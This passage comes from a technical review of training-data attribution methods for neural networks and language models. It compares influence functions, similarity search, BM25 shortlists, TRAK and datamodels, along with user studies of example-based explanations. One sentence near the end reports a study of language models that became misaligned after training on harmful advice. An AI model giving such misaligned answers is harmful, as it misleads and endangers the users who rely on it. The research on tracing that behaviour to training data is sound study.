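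In mathematics and programming, methods tended to agree when the examples had the same structure. For one mathematics query, the answer broke the problem into parts, as did the answers of its gradient neighbours, but not those of its neighbours by final-layer state. In reading comprehension and fact questions, agreement depended more on the type of question or answer. One common type was questions that the passage didn't give enough information to answer.

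Refusals formed their own group. Raw gradients, final-layer states and embeddings often put refusals of unsafe requests next to answers about the model's knowledge cutoff. The topics are unrelated, but both kinds of training example teach a fixed response that has little to do with solving a task.

The readings also show that counting shared examples can miss similarities between two lists. Schoenegger and Roth chose one reading-comprehension query because its gradient and final-layer neighbours overlapped so little, yet the query and every neighbour on both lists showed the model how to respond when information is missing. The lists would therefore give different answers about which records to delete, but the same answer about what kind of example lay behind the response. The readings covered only the two most extreme documents for each pair of methods on each data set, so they cannot show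 how common this is.

### Shortlisting candidates for influence

For a single query, Anders and colleagues needed about an hour on 16 graphics processors to compute the influence of 100,000 short documents on OLMo2-1B, and a pretraining corpus is many thousands of times larger. Searching for similar examples first and computing influence only for those would avoid most of this computation, provided that the influential examples are among the similar ones.

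*FastIF* (Guo, Rajani and colleagues, 2020) used nearest neighbours in BERT's final representation to shortlist training examples for an influence search. With more than 390,000 sentence pairs in the training set, a full search took over two hours per query. Shortlisting 1,000 neighbours made it about ten times faster. Adding a quicker Hessian calculation and four processors made it about eighty times faster overall, so a query took a minute and a half.

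They also computed influence for the whole training set and counted how many of the most influential examples were in the shortlist. The next table shows their figures alongside those for BM25 on OLMo2-1B. A shortlist chosen at random from, say, 10% of the data would contain about 10% of the most influential examples.

| Shortlist | Share of the data | Most influential examples kept |
|---|---|---|
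| 5,000 nearest neighbours, BERT | about 1.3% | about 20% |
| 50,000 nearest neighbours, BERT | about 13% | almost 60% |
| 1,000 documents by BM25, OLMo2-1B | 1% | 28% |
| 20,000 documents by BM25, OLMo2-1B | 20% | about 65% |

The studies used different models, data and influence estimates, but their results are similar. A shortlist includes far more of the most influential examples than a random sample does, but one small enough to save 99% of the work leaves out more than two-thirds of them. The fastest version of FastIF used only 1,000 neighbours, so it must have left out at least as many as the list of 5,000 did.

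Guo and colleagues report that their fast scores correlated at over 95% with the full influence scores. The correlation covers only examples on the shortlist, since the others have no fast scores, so it can't measure what the shortlist missed. Retraining without the top examples from either search was a more relevant check, and it changed the loss on the query by similar amounts. The check covered only ten queries, but it suggests that some of the missing examples had near-equivalents on the shortlist.

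The shortlist also tended to lose more of the examples that supported BERT's prediction than of those that opposed it. This happened both when the prediction was correct and when it was wrong, in which case the shortlist kept more of the examples that favoured the right answer. Most explanations are meant to show the supporting examples.

Anders and colleagues recommend shortlisting with BM25 and refining with influence. To support this, they labelled BM25's top 100 documents for each query as positive and 100 random documents as negative, then scored all of them by influence. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) was 0.83, which means that a randomly chosen positive document had an 83% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen negative one, compared with 50% for guessing.

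This shows that documents that share many words with the query usually have more influence than random ones. But a BM25 shortlist depends on the most influential documents sharing many words with the query, which this result doesn't establish. The reverse test, with the 100 most influential documents as the positives and BM25 as the score, gave 0.63. Anders and colleagues acknowledge that BM25 may therefore miss a considerable share of the most influential documents. The 0.63 may be somewhat too low, because they pooled scores across queries and BM25 scores are generally higher for longer queries. But the counts in the table don't depend on pooling and support the same conclusion.

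Schoenegger and Roth advise choosing the shortlist with a method from the same family as the final one. For influence, this means a simpler gradient score, which avoids the Hessian calculation but saves little other computation unless someone has already stored the training gradients in compressed form. They did not measure how many of the most influential documents such a shortlist would keep. It could lose many because of the reversals between plain and Hessian-adjusted rankings.

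To avoid computing gradients for every document, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026), in *Influcoder*, compute gradient similarities for a sample of documents and train a small text encoder to reproduce the ranking. Scoring a document then takes one pass through the encoder, which is about 35 times faster than computing gradients on the four-billion-parameter model being explained. With as few as 300 training samples, the encoder matched the model's gradient rankings better than gradients from smaller versions of the model did. Searching by the model's own internal states did worse than every gradient method they tried.

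The encoder is much less accurate on data unlike its training sample, so that sample would need to be representative of the corpus. The encoder also learns cosine similarities between gradients without the Hessian. Kachler and colleagues judged the rankings by each document's average influence over 800 queries, so their results don't show how well the encoder would find candidates for a single query.

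BM25 shortlists remain in use because they are simple and need little compute. *Farewell to Aimless Large-scale Pretraining* (2023) describes selecting pretraining data with a BM25 shortlist, followed by influence scores from the last layer. Grosse and colleagues, who also shortlisted with BM25, warn that the filter "significantly biases the results". If two queries lead to different influential texts, the model may have learned the two answers from different sources, or BM25 may have supplied different candidates. Researchers can still use a shortlist to find documents that are both on the query's subject and influential. They cannot use it to show that a model relies on texts that share the query's wording, because the filter has already removed most of the others.

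## Whether the examples make sense to readers

The methods mostly return different examples, so a user has to choose between methods. One way is to check whether the examples make sense as reasons for the prediction. Researchers have studied this with automatic tests, which mostly compare labels, and with experiments in which people see the examples and judge the prediction.

### Three automatic tests

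Hanawa and colleagues designed their tests for explanations of the form "this image is a cat because similar training images were cats". They used logistic regression and neural networks on six data sets of images, texts and tables. They explained 500 predictions for each model and repeated the procedure ten times.

The model randomisation test compares a method's ranking of the training examples under the trained model with its ranking under a model with random parameters. If the two are nearly the same, the ranking hardly depends on what the model learned. In the identical class test, a method succeeds if its top-ranked example has the label that the model predicted. For the identical subclass test, Hanawa and colleagues merged the original classes at random into two large ones, A and B, so that cats, frogs and trucks might all belong to A, and trained a model to tell only A from B. A method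 succeeds if its top-ranked example for a cat is another cat. The last two columns below show average success rates.

| Score | Randomisation test | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of raw inputs | Failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Dot product, last hidden layer | Failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
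| Influence function | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Relative influence | Passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Gradient dot product | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Gradient cosine | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

The results behind the averages vary widely. For a neural network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the label of the influence function's top example matched the prediction 10% of the time, no better than a random choice among ten classes. For a logistic regression that sorted questions by type, it matched 86% of the time.

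Searches of the raw input automatically fail the randomisation test because they never use the model. Searches using all hidden layers, and those using dot products in the last layer, failed because their rankings under the trained and random models had a correlation above 0.7 on at least one data set. A random network can preserve much of the similarity between inputs, as the untrained network in Yan and colleagues' synthetic task did. The 0.7 threshold was generous, since the last-layer cosine passed despite a correlation of 0.60 on a data set of images described by 19 measurements each.

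The gradient cosine's near-perfect score on the class test comes partly from its formula, which in logistic regression includes the cosine between the two examples' residuals. That cosine can be negative only when the examples' labels differ. A search of the last layer doesn't use labels, so it finds examples of the right class only if the network has grouped them together. The subclass test is a fairer comparison in this respect, since its labels don't distinguish cats from frogs. The cosine between residuals alone did about as well as chance on that test, so the gradient cosine's lead must come from the rest of the gradient.

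### Why the same outliers keep appearing

The influence function and the gradient dot product do badly because they favor examples with long gradients, as they did in Pezeshkpour and colleagues' experiment with BERT. A training image whose gradient has length 20 and a cosine of only 0.06 with the query's gradient has a dot product 1.2 times as large as an image whose gradient has length 1 and points in the same direction as the query's. On CIFAR-10, Hanawa and colleagues found that both methods' top examples came from the few images with very long gradients, often regardless of class.

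Dividing by the gradients' lengths usually helps. For a neural network that recognizes handwritten digits, it raised the influence function's success rate on the class test from 0.09 to 0.82. But on CIFAR-10 it raised the rate only from 0.10 to 0.12, so length cannot be the only problem there. When Hanawa and colleagues replaced the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, a related measure of curvature, and again divided by length, the rate was 0.93. This suggests that the Hessian calculation was also part of the problem.

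*RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) used an influence function to find the most influential supporting training image for each of 10,000 test images. The same images often recurred. The function returned only 2,704 different images for a logistic regression on handwritten digits, and 2,279 for a small network on CIFAR-10. The models also fitted these images badly. The digit model gave their correct labels an average probability of 0.17.

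One example comes from a network that guesses the language of a surname. The network correctly classified "Vasyukov" as Russian. The most influential supporting examples included Tokovoi, Nasikan and Bakai, all Russian names that the network had misclassified as Japanese. Their large gradients push the network towards answering "Russian" more often. A person who asks why the network classified Vasyukov as Russian would learn little from these names.

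Influential examples are also rarely the ones most similar to the query. Barshan and colleagues compared lists of up to 20 influential examples with the query's nearest neighbours and found an overlap of 1.3 to 2.7% for the digits and 0.67 to 1.24% for CIFAR-10.

### Limiting an example's effect on other predictions

Barshan and colleagues introduced relative influence to filter out examples that affect everything. In the influence function's derivation, a small extra weight ε on training example i shifts the parameters by about −εH⁻¹gᵢ. An outlier shifts them a long way, so it changes many predictions, including the one being explained. Relative influence allows every example the same total shift, δ, and ranks the examples by how much each could change the query's loss within that limit. The largest weight that example i can have is δ/‖H⁻¹gᵢ‖. Multiplying this by the influence on the query,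 gᵀH⁻¹gᵢ, and dropping δ, which is the same for all examples, gives

gᵀH⁻¹gᵢ / ‖H⁻¹gᵢ‖

A second version, used in the table above, limits the expected squared change in the model's losses instead of the shift in its parameters. This makes the divisor √(gᵢᵀH⁻¹gᵢ).

With the limit on parameters, the top supporting examples for the 10,000 test images included 8,582 different images for the digits and 8,264 for CIFAR-10. The models fitted these examples well, giving the correct label an average probability of more than 0.9. For the name Vasyukov, the top examples were now Russian names such as Gasyukov, Tzarakov and Haryukov. For a red truck that the CIFAR-10 network had mistaken for a car, they were red cars of a similar shape.

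Most of these examples are not the query's nearest neighbours, although they look like the results of a similarity search. The overlap was 26 to 35% for the digits and 2.6 to 5.6% for CIFAR-10.

Barshan and colleagues also tested the effect of the new examples by removing the top example for each of 100 test digits and retraining the logistic regression. The loss on the query rose by an average of 0.0106 for the influence function's choice, 0.0084 for relative influence's and 0.0048 for the nearest neighbour. The standard errors of the first two figures, 0.0023 and 0.0027, are too large to tell them apart. Over the whole training set, however, the influence function's choice changed the losses about eleven times as much as relative influence's did. In this simple model, then, relative influence found examples that affected the query but had much less effect on everything else.

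### Rewarding plausibility

The class and subclass tests assume that an example with the wrong label is a bad explanation, but training on a mislabelled photograph may be what changed the prediction. In Koh and Liang's classifier, images of dogs helped the network recognise a fish. A method that leaves out such examples will look more sensible but may be less faithful. Similarly, if one badly fitted image does affect thousands of predictions, a method that lists it thousands of times is accurate.

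The scores support this objection. A program that chose a random training image with the predicted label would pass the identical class test every time. On the subclass test, the cosine similarity between raw inputs scored 0.621, almost the same as the 0.636 for last-layer representations, although raw inputs contain no information about the model. Only the randomisation test, of the three, concerns faithfulness, and it shows that a ranking depends on the model but not that the ranking puts the right examples first.

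In *AIDE*, Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) describe a case where filtering out outliers removed relevant examples. They added 110 French messages to the training data of a spam filter, 88 labelled as spam and 22 as legitimate. The filter learned to treat French messages as spam, with 83% accuracy on French test messages. When they explained its decisions on such messages, French spam made up 93% of the supporting examples from the influence function and 59% of those from relative influence. Legitimate French messages made up 91% of the opposing examples from the influence function and 25% of those from relative influence. Nematov and colleagues attribute the difference to the French messages conflicting with one another and having high loss, which led relative influence to play them down.

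Hanawa and colleagues reply that the tests are minimum requirements for one type of explanation, the kind that justifies a prediction by similar examples. They set aside explanations that look for harmful or unusual data. "This is a cat because a similar image was a dog" fails as a justification, however much the dog image affected training. They also cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. A user who gets a nonsensical reason may reject a correct prediction.

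This reply is sound but limited. On its account, a low score is a reason not to show influential examples as similar cases, but it does not establish whether the influence estimates are accurate. Nor does a high score establish that an explanation is faithful, because the tests are only minimum requirements. Hanawa and colleagues recommend the gradient cosine for practical use because it did well on all three tests, but they acknowledge that the tests cover only limited aspects of faithfulness and plausibility.

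Which examples are useful also depends on the reader. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) treats the criteria for a good explanation as specific to the application, and distinguishes examples that support a prediction from examples that would change it. Barshan and colleagues suggest that a data scientist who doubts their data may want to see both outliers and typical examples. *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023) reports interviews with practitioners in high-risk fields, in which developers and end-users had different priorities, although both groups liked the idea of learning about a model through its training data.

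### What people infer from similar cases

Experiments with people show that a sensible example can make a model's mistake look reasonable. This complicates the argument from algorithm aversion, which depends on sensible examples helping people trust a model when they should.

*Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) reports two experiments with 349 people in total. Participants saw handwritten digits, each with a network's classification, and rated how correct the classification was from 1 to 5. Half the conditions included the three nearest training images as an explanation. The others included three unrelated labelled digits, so that the screens looked alike. The experiments also varied the share of wrong classifications, from 3% to 60%.

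The nearest neighbours had no reliable effect on ratings of correct classifications, but they made wrong classifications seem more correct, raising the average rating from 1.62 to 1.82 in the first experiment and from 1.24 to 1.40 in the second. In a typical error, the network read a 6 as a 0, and the neighbours were 0s that looked like 6s. Ford and colleagues suggest that people were more forgiving because the network seemed to be working consistently from misleading data. Participants' trust in the system as a whole fell as the error rate rose, and the examples did not change that trust.

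The effect is small, and people still rated the errors as wrong. But they could all read digits without the network's help, whereas a loan officer usually can't tell at a glance whether a borrower will repay. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) therefore compared familiar digits with digits in Kannada, a script from southern India, again with three nearest neighbours for each classification. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025) describes how non-experts struggle to use such neighbours in unfamiliar domains.

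In the later paper, Ford and Keane tested a different way of choosing examples. They showed 98 native English speakers 36 Kannada digits, half of them misclassified. One group saw the three nearest neighbours, while the other saw three images typical of the predicted class, chosen by comparing parts of each training image with the median image of the class. The group that saw typical images rated the errors as less correct on average (2.49, compared with 2.83), and the two groups rated correct classifications almost the same (4.33 and 4.35). Those who saw typical images also judged faster and more accurately.

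The typical images were further from the query than the nearest neighbours were, which is probably why they helped. A strange digit stands out next to three ordinary ones, but its nearest neighbours are likely to be strange in the same way. The formula that ranks the typical images uses the predicted class but not the query, so these images reveal little about why the network made this mistake. Examples that explain less can therefore make people better at catching errors. The experiment had no group without examples, so it cannot show whether the nearest neighbours were better or worse than no examples.

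People may also use only part of a list of examples. In *Comparables XAI* (2026), participants thought aloud as they estimated values, such as house prices, from similar examples. Some relied on only the closest one or two, and one reasoned that similar houses should have similar prices. This is a sensible way to value a house, but the top few examples may not match what a network predicts. In Yan and colleagues' bidding task, the six strongest cases pointed to a different bid from the one the network chose.

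### Contrasting cases

A contrasting case has the opposite outcome, such as a borrower who resembled the baker but repaid. It could show how far a precedent extends. Gates, Leake and Wilkerson tested this in *Cases are King* with a program that predicts whether someone leaving a pub is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The program decides by finding the most similar recorded case, so Dodge's objection that most models do not look up past cases doesn't apply.

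They recruited 110 people and analysed responses from the 89 who completed all 12 trials correctly. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation, three times each: the nearest case alone, the nearest case with a table of similarities and differences, the same information as text, and the nearest case together with the nearest case that had the opposite outcome. After each trial, participants rated from 1 to 5 whether the explanation gave good information for assessing the decision, whether it was convincing, and whether they would trust the system in future.

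Showing a contrasting case along with the nearest case lowered ratings of convincingness and trust by about 0.3 points each compared with showing the nearest case alone, although Gates and colleagues had expected it to help. It also lowered the rating for good information once they adjusted for wrong predictions and for how similar the nearest case was. The average ratings remained on the positive side of the scale.

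Lower ratings do not necessarily mean a worse explanation. Gates and colleagues chose the 12 cases so that the program would get about half of them wrong, and did not tell the participants. Someone who became less convinced after seeing a similar drinker with the opposite result may therefore have been reasoning well. The study measured opinions of the explanations, so it can't show whether the contrasting case helped people spot the errors. Gates and colleagues report that an earlier study by Doyle and colleagues found contrasting cases useful when people thought a recommendation was incorrect, but of little effect overall.

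Using AIDE, an influence-based method, Nematov and colleagues reached a more favourable result for contrast. AIDE sorts influential training examples into four groups by whether they support or oppose the prediction and whether they share the query's label. Within each group, it prioritises examples that are similar to the query and different from each other. The user sees two groups when the prediction is correct or ambiguous, and all four when it is wrong.

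The study had 33 unpaid volunteers, including professors, doctoral students and master's students. Of the 16 who knew more about machine learning, 88% agreed that the explanation helped them understand a correct prediction, 88% a wrong one and 69% an ambiguous one. Among the others, 87% agreed for the correct prediction, 67% for the wrong one and 73% for the ambiguous one. All 33 said that the contrast between groups improved their understanding.

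That unanimity is weaker evidence than it appears, because participants reported whether they understood and no task checked whether they did. They also saw only one method, which Nematov and colleagues say was meant to keep them from guessing the preferred answer. The question about contrast was also leading. Gates and colleagues instead compared ratings with and without contrast, which is a better way to find out whether people like it.

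### The missing comparison

The AIDE study shows people influential examples, but AIDE also selects them for similarity, so the responses cannot separate the effect of influence from that of similarity. Barshan and colleagues mention an earlier study in which Zhou and colleagues gave users the most influential examples alongside each prediction and measured trust. Barshan and colleagues leave a large user study of their own method to future work.

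No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have shown influential examples and similar examples to the same participants. Recent work often uses "example-based" to mean nearest neighbours only. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses AI models in place of human participants to judge predictions on census data. Its example-based explanation is the two nearest training records, with their labels and the model's predictions for them. The belief that readers find similar examples more helpful than influential ones therefore rests on the automatic tests and on researchers' own reading of the lists.

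A direct comparison would need to measure more than preference. Participants could judge which predictions are wrong, as in Ford and Keane's experiment, or predict how the model will classify new inputs. They might well rate similar examples higher but perform worse with them on both tasks.

### What an example leaves open

Even an accurately chosen example can mislead. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, argue from psychology and philosophy that people fill in whatever an explanation omits. In their hypothetical case, a network that classifies animals as carnivores or non-carnivores correctly labels a cat a carnivore, and the explanation is a training image of a tiger.

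A reader could take the tiger as an analogy, another case to compare with the cat. The reader could also take it as a counterfactual claim about training, that the network would have been less sure about the cat if it had never seen the tiger. The image doesn't show which is meant. Suppose the network then wrongly calls a lion a non-carnivore and the explanation is the same tiger. The reader may take this tiger as a contrast and wonder why the network treats the lion differently.

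A caption could settle this by stating that the tiger is a similar case, or that removing it would change the prediction by a certain amount. The reader would still not know which feature of the tiger mattered. The network may have learned that members of the cat family eat meat, or that striped animals do. A reader who assumes it learned about cats will expect it to get a zebra right, while one who assumes it learned about stripes will expect it to call the zebra a carnivore. Jacovi and colleagues count an explanation as successful only if the reader's picture of the model after seeing it does not conflict with the model's behaviour on other inputs. They recommend letting readers test their guesses on more inputs.

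Nematov and colleagues did something similar for a photograph of a fish that their network had classified as a dog. The supporting and opposing examples all contained people, but the supporting examples with the other label did not. They guessed that the network associated people with dogs. They then looked through its other errors and found more misclassified fish photographed with people. A program can also do part of this work for images. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) maps which parts of a training image affected a prediction, and tests the maps by masking those parts and retraining.

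With text, researchers often have to read many examples and look for a common trait. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that many of the examples that influenced whether a language model declined to answer involved questions without an available answer. The paper confirms the pattern with a concept direction, a vector whose dot product with a representation measures how strongly a trait is present. The most and least influential examples both scored well above the average training example for unanswerability, but they did not have the highest scores, so a search for the strongest instances of the trait would have returned a different list.

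*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) studied language models that became misaligned after training on harmful advice, and found no convincing explanation of what made the influential examples different. Influence scores identified examples that raised or lowered the rate of misaligned answers when the models trained on them. High scores were somewhat associated with advice that was more wrong and more assertive, but selecting training data by those two traits instead of influence had a weaker effect.

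## What happens when the named examples are removed

If a prediction depends on certain training examples, a network trained without them should predict something different. Researchers can check this by deleting the examples, retraining the network and comparing the two outputs for the same query. They can run this test on the examples named by any method. The bank, for instance, could leave out the café owner's record, train a new network and see whether its output for the baker is still a refusal. The removal test in Yan and colleagues' synthetic task refitted only the last layer and could not distinguish between the methods. Retraining the whole network also lets the earlier layers change, but it creates another problem.

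### Noise from random seeds

Two networks trained on the same data usually differ, because training starts from random parameters and takes the examples in a random order. The baker's score may therefore change after retraining even if the deleted record had no effect. Averaging over many runs reduces this noise slowly. Suppose the baker's predicted chance of repaying varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and deleting the café owner's record lowers it by 0.1 points. The difference between two averages of n runs has a standard error of 2√(2/n) points. Reducing it to 0.05 points takes 3,200 runs with the record and 3,200 without it.

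Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, ran the retraining test on MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's photographs. For each of 500 test images, they deleted up to 20 nearest neighbours, measured by cosine similarity in the last layer, and retrained. They did the same with the most influential examples for 100 test images. The table shows how often the predicted label changed.

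| Images deleted | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours | 21.2% | 23.2% | 22.8% | 23.4% | 19.5% |
| CIFAR-10, most influential | 23% | 19% | 22% | 19% | 21% |
| MNIST, nearest neighbours | 0.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| MNIST, most influential | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Yadav and Chaudhuri saw little difference between the two methods and suggested that subsampling was the reason. To save computation, they had searched only 1,000 training images for influential ones. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a random sample of 1,000 would miss a query's most influential image 98% of the time.

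The CIFAR-10 rows suggest a second reason. Deleting one image changed about as many labels as deleting 20, and a single image out of 50,000 is unlikely to decide a fifth of all predictions. The loss also fell for about 70% of the test images after their neighbours were deleted, although losing helpful examples should raise it. Retraining itself probably caused most of the label changes. The study did not delete random images as a control, which would have shown how many. The study is therefore poor evidence that the two methods are equally good at finding the images that matter.

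### The linear datamodeling score

Deleting large groups of examples has effects that are easier to see. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) use this in *TRAK* to grade attribution methods with the linear datamodeling score. They draw 100 random subsets, each half the training set, and train networks on each. For a given query, they sum a method's scores for the examples in each subset to predict the output of the networks trained on it. The linear datamodeling score is the Spearman correlation between these sums and the networks' actual outputs, averaged over many queries.

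Suppose a method gives three examples the scores 3, 1 and −2. It predicts 4 for the first and second, 1 for the first and third, and −1 for the second and third. If the outputs of networks trained on these pairs fall in the same order, the method gets a perfect score of 1. To reduce the noise from random seeds, Park and colleagues trained five networks on every subset and averaged their outputs.

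The score tests how well a method accounts for the whole training set more than it tests the short list that a user sees, since a random half of the set contains about five of any top ten examples. It also assumes that the effect of a group of examples is the sum of their individual effects, which was not true of the duplicate loans in the worked example. Deleting the top-ranked examples together is a separate test, and a method may do better on one test than on the other.

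The most direct way to predict retrained outputs is to fit the scores to them. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, at 17 seconds per network. For each test image, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the output from which training images were present. The regression's coefficients, one for each training image, are the datamodel. On new random halves, the predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average output of 100 networks trained on each half.

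That figure pools different test images. A network trained on nearly any half of the data gives an easy image a high output, which raises the pooled correlation, so the figure can't be compared with a linear datamodeling score. Datamodels also describe the average network that a training procedure produces. They can show that networks trained on these loans tend to refuse the baker because of certain records, but the bank's own network may differ from that average.

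### Similar images and images that matter

Ilyas and colleagues also used their datamodels to test similarity. For each of 300 test images, they looked for the smallest set of training images whose deletion makes retrained networks misclassify the test image on average. When datamodels chose the images, deleting 40 was enough for 20% of the test images. The best of the other methods, which were influence functions, TracIn and distance in a network's representation space, needed more than 600 deletions to reach 20%.

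The training images with the largest datamodel coefficients look like the query. Similar images tend to matter, but a similarity ranking also includes many that could be removed with little effect on the prediction.

TRAK aims for the accuracy of datamodels with far fewer networks. Like the kernel surrogate, it treats the network as linear and represents each example by an output gradient, here shortened by random projection. Let φ and φᵢ now stand for these shortened gradients, and let G again be Σᵢ φᵢφᵢᵀ. For a single network, the score of training example i is

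(1 − pᵢ) · φᵢᵀG⁻¹φ

where pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to the example's correct label. The first factor is a residual and the second is a curvature-weighted similarity, so this is the influence score of a linear readout with gradients in place of representations. TRAK averages each factor over several networks trained on random subsets. For tasks with more than two classes, it also sets the smallest scores to zero.

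The next table gives linear datamodeling scores, with the number of trained networks in brackets. In QNLI, a language model judges whether a sentence answers a question. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | QNLI | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.271 (20) | 0.416 (10) | 0.188 (100) |
| Datamodels | 0.199 (5,000) | 0.344 (20,000) | 0.145 (30,000) |
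| Influence function, last layer | 0.037 (1) | 0.114 (1) | 0.037 (20) |
| TracIn | 0.056 (20) | 0.077 (1) | 0.008 (1) |

Datamodels can outperform TRAK when they are fitted to more networks. Park and colleagues also tested similarity between last-layer representations, counting it as negative when the labels differed, and concluded that it could not meaningfully predict the behavior of retrained networks.

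Removing parts of TRAK's formula showed which ones matter. On a two-class portion of CIFAR-10, the full formula scored 0.499. Without the residual it scored 0.391, and without G⁻¹ only 0.056. Correcting for leverage made no difference here, probably because one image among thousands rarely has much leverage, although it did change the order of the four loans. On the full CIFAR-10, replacing the gradients with last-layer representations cut the score from 0.413 to 0.120. A nearest-neighbour search lacks the residual, the curvature term (G⁻¹) and the information from earlier layers, all of which improved TRAK's score.

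*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses TRAK's errors mathematically for models with fewer parameters than training examples. Treating the model as linear adds substantial error, but the scores can still separate highly influential examples from unimportant ones. Shortening the gradients too much can make the scores unable to separate them.

Park and colleagues also deleted top-ranked examples from the training data of CLIP, a type of network that learns to match pictures with captions. For each of 100 picture–caption pairs, they deleted the 400 training pairs that a method ranked highest, less than 0.5% of the data, and retrained ten times. Deleting the pairs ranked highest by TRAK lowered the cosine similarity between the picture and its caption by 0.36, compared with 0.11 for the nearest neighbours. Deleting those ranked highest by TracIn had no significant effect.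 For a picture of giraffes, the nearest neighbours all showed giraffes, but TRAK's top examples were pairs whose captions included "a couple of animals", whether or not the picture showed a giraffe. The original picture's caption did not mention giraffes, so training pairs with similar wording could help the network learn to match it.

### A better embedding for images

The choice of embedding can change this result. In *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images*, Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023) used embeddings from a network trained on the training images without their labels. They ranked only images from the query's class, and found this restriction critical. To measure closeness, they trained a linear classifier to separate the query from all the training images in its class, so that the ranking depended on what was distinctive about the query.

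They deleted training images for each of 100 CIFAR-10 queries and retrained. Deleting at most 1,280 images chosen by their ranking caused misclassification of 55% of the queries, compared with 31% for datamodels built from 10,000 networks and 28% for TRAK with 20 networks. In another test, they kept the images but gave them wrong labels. Fewer than 30 wrong labels were enough to cause misclassification of 47% of the queries, close to the 50% for datamodels built from 300,000 networks. TRAK reached 20% with 100 networks.

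These results do not overturn the earlier ones, because datamodels built from 300,000 networks still changed predictions with fewer deletions. Singla and colleagues had to delete almost 500 examples to change 23% of the predictions, whereas Ilyas and colleagues changed 20% by deleting 40. The two studies used different queries and search procedures, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

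An embedding from outside the explained network can predict the effects of removal because the test deletes hundreds of images at once and averages over training runs. A search for similar images can collect most of the training pictures of, say, small planes seen from below, and any network trained without them will probably do badly on another such picture. So the test gives much more evidence about what networks in general learn from the data than about what one network relied on. Singla and colleagues also found that an embedding trained with labels did worse than one trained without them. The network's own last layer, the usual place to look for similar cases, may therefore be a poorer guide to the effects of removal than an outside embedding.

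*GUDA* (2026) divides an image generator's training data into groups and estimates how well the generator would explain an image if each group were left out of training. Average CLIP similarity was sometimes competitive at ranking the groups but typically weaker at finding the most important one.

### Influence functions in deep networks

Retraining without an example measures what influence functions estimate. Koh and Liang had shown good agreement between the two for one deep network, but it had only 2,600 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi tested larger networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020). They deleted a training image, continued training from the finished parameters for 6% of the original number of steps, and measured the change in the query's loss. The table shows the Spearman correlation between these changes and the influence estimates for networks trained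 with a penalty on large weights, ordered from shallowest to deepest.

| Network | MNIST, hardest image | MNIST, median image | CIFAR-10, hardest image | CIFAR-10, median image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

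Each figure comes from one test image and its 40 most influential training images. A correlation over 40 points has a standard error of about 0.16, so the small differences mean little, but the correlation clearly declines with depth. It also varied across test images, from 0.38 to 0.92 for the small network on a tenth of MNIST.

Basu and colleagues also tested networks on measurements of iris flowers. These networks were small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, so a poor approximation of it cannot explain the drops they found. The correlation fell from 0.97 with the penalty on weights to 0.51 without it, and from 0.82 to 0.56 when they widened the network from 8 to 50 units.

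On ImageNet, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15, but the retraining results were also unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the original network for two more passes with no image removed, one test image's loss fell by 0.679. Deleting one photograph out of 1.2 million would hardly change the loss that much. The researchers suggested testing groups of images instead.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch to five sources:

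- Retraining from scratch starts at random parameters and may reach a different solution, while the influence function estimates a small move away from the finished ones.
- Damping keeps the estimated parameters close to the old ones.
- Most networks stop training before they reach a minimum, so further training changes them even if no example is missing.
- The influence function replaces a curve with a straight line.
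- The program computes H⁻¹g only approximately.

The last two are errors in the calculation, and for most networks Bae and colleagues found them to be at most a tenth the size of the rest. The others arise because the influence function and retraining measure different things. Basu and colleagues had partly attributed their low correlations to the straight-line approximation, which they expected to worsen as the loss curves more sharply in deep networks. Damping and unfinished training can also explain those correlations, but the random starting point cannot, because they retrained from the finished parameters.

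The influence function does approximate the proximal Bregman response well, which is the local adjustment to the finished network described earlier. In the bank example, it estimates how the refusal would change if someone adjusted the network to stop fitting the gardener's loan while keeping its other outputs nearly the same. This estimate is useful for finding mislabelled records, but it does not justify telling the baker that the bank would have approved their loan if the gardener had never borrowed.

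Judging a method by a target chosen to resemble it is somewhat circular. But researchers can compute the new target by further training, so they can use it to check whether a faster or more refined estimate is also more accurate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes the original form of influence functions as performing poorly in practice and presents the proximal version as a response.

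### Following the whole training run

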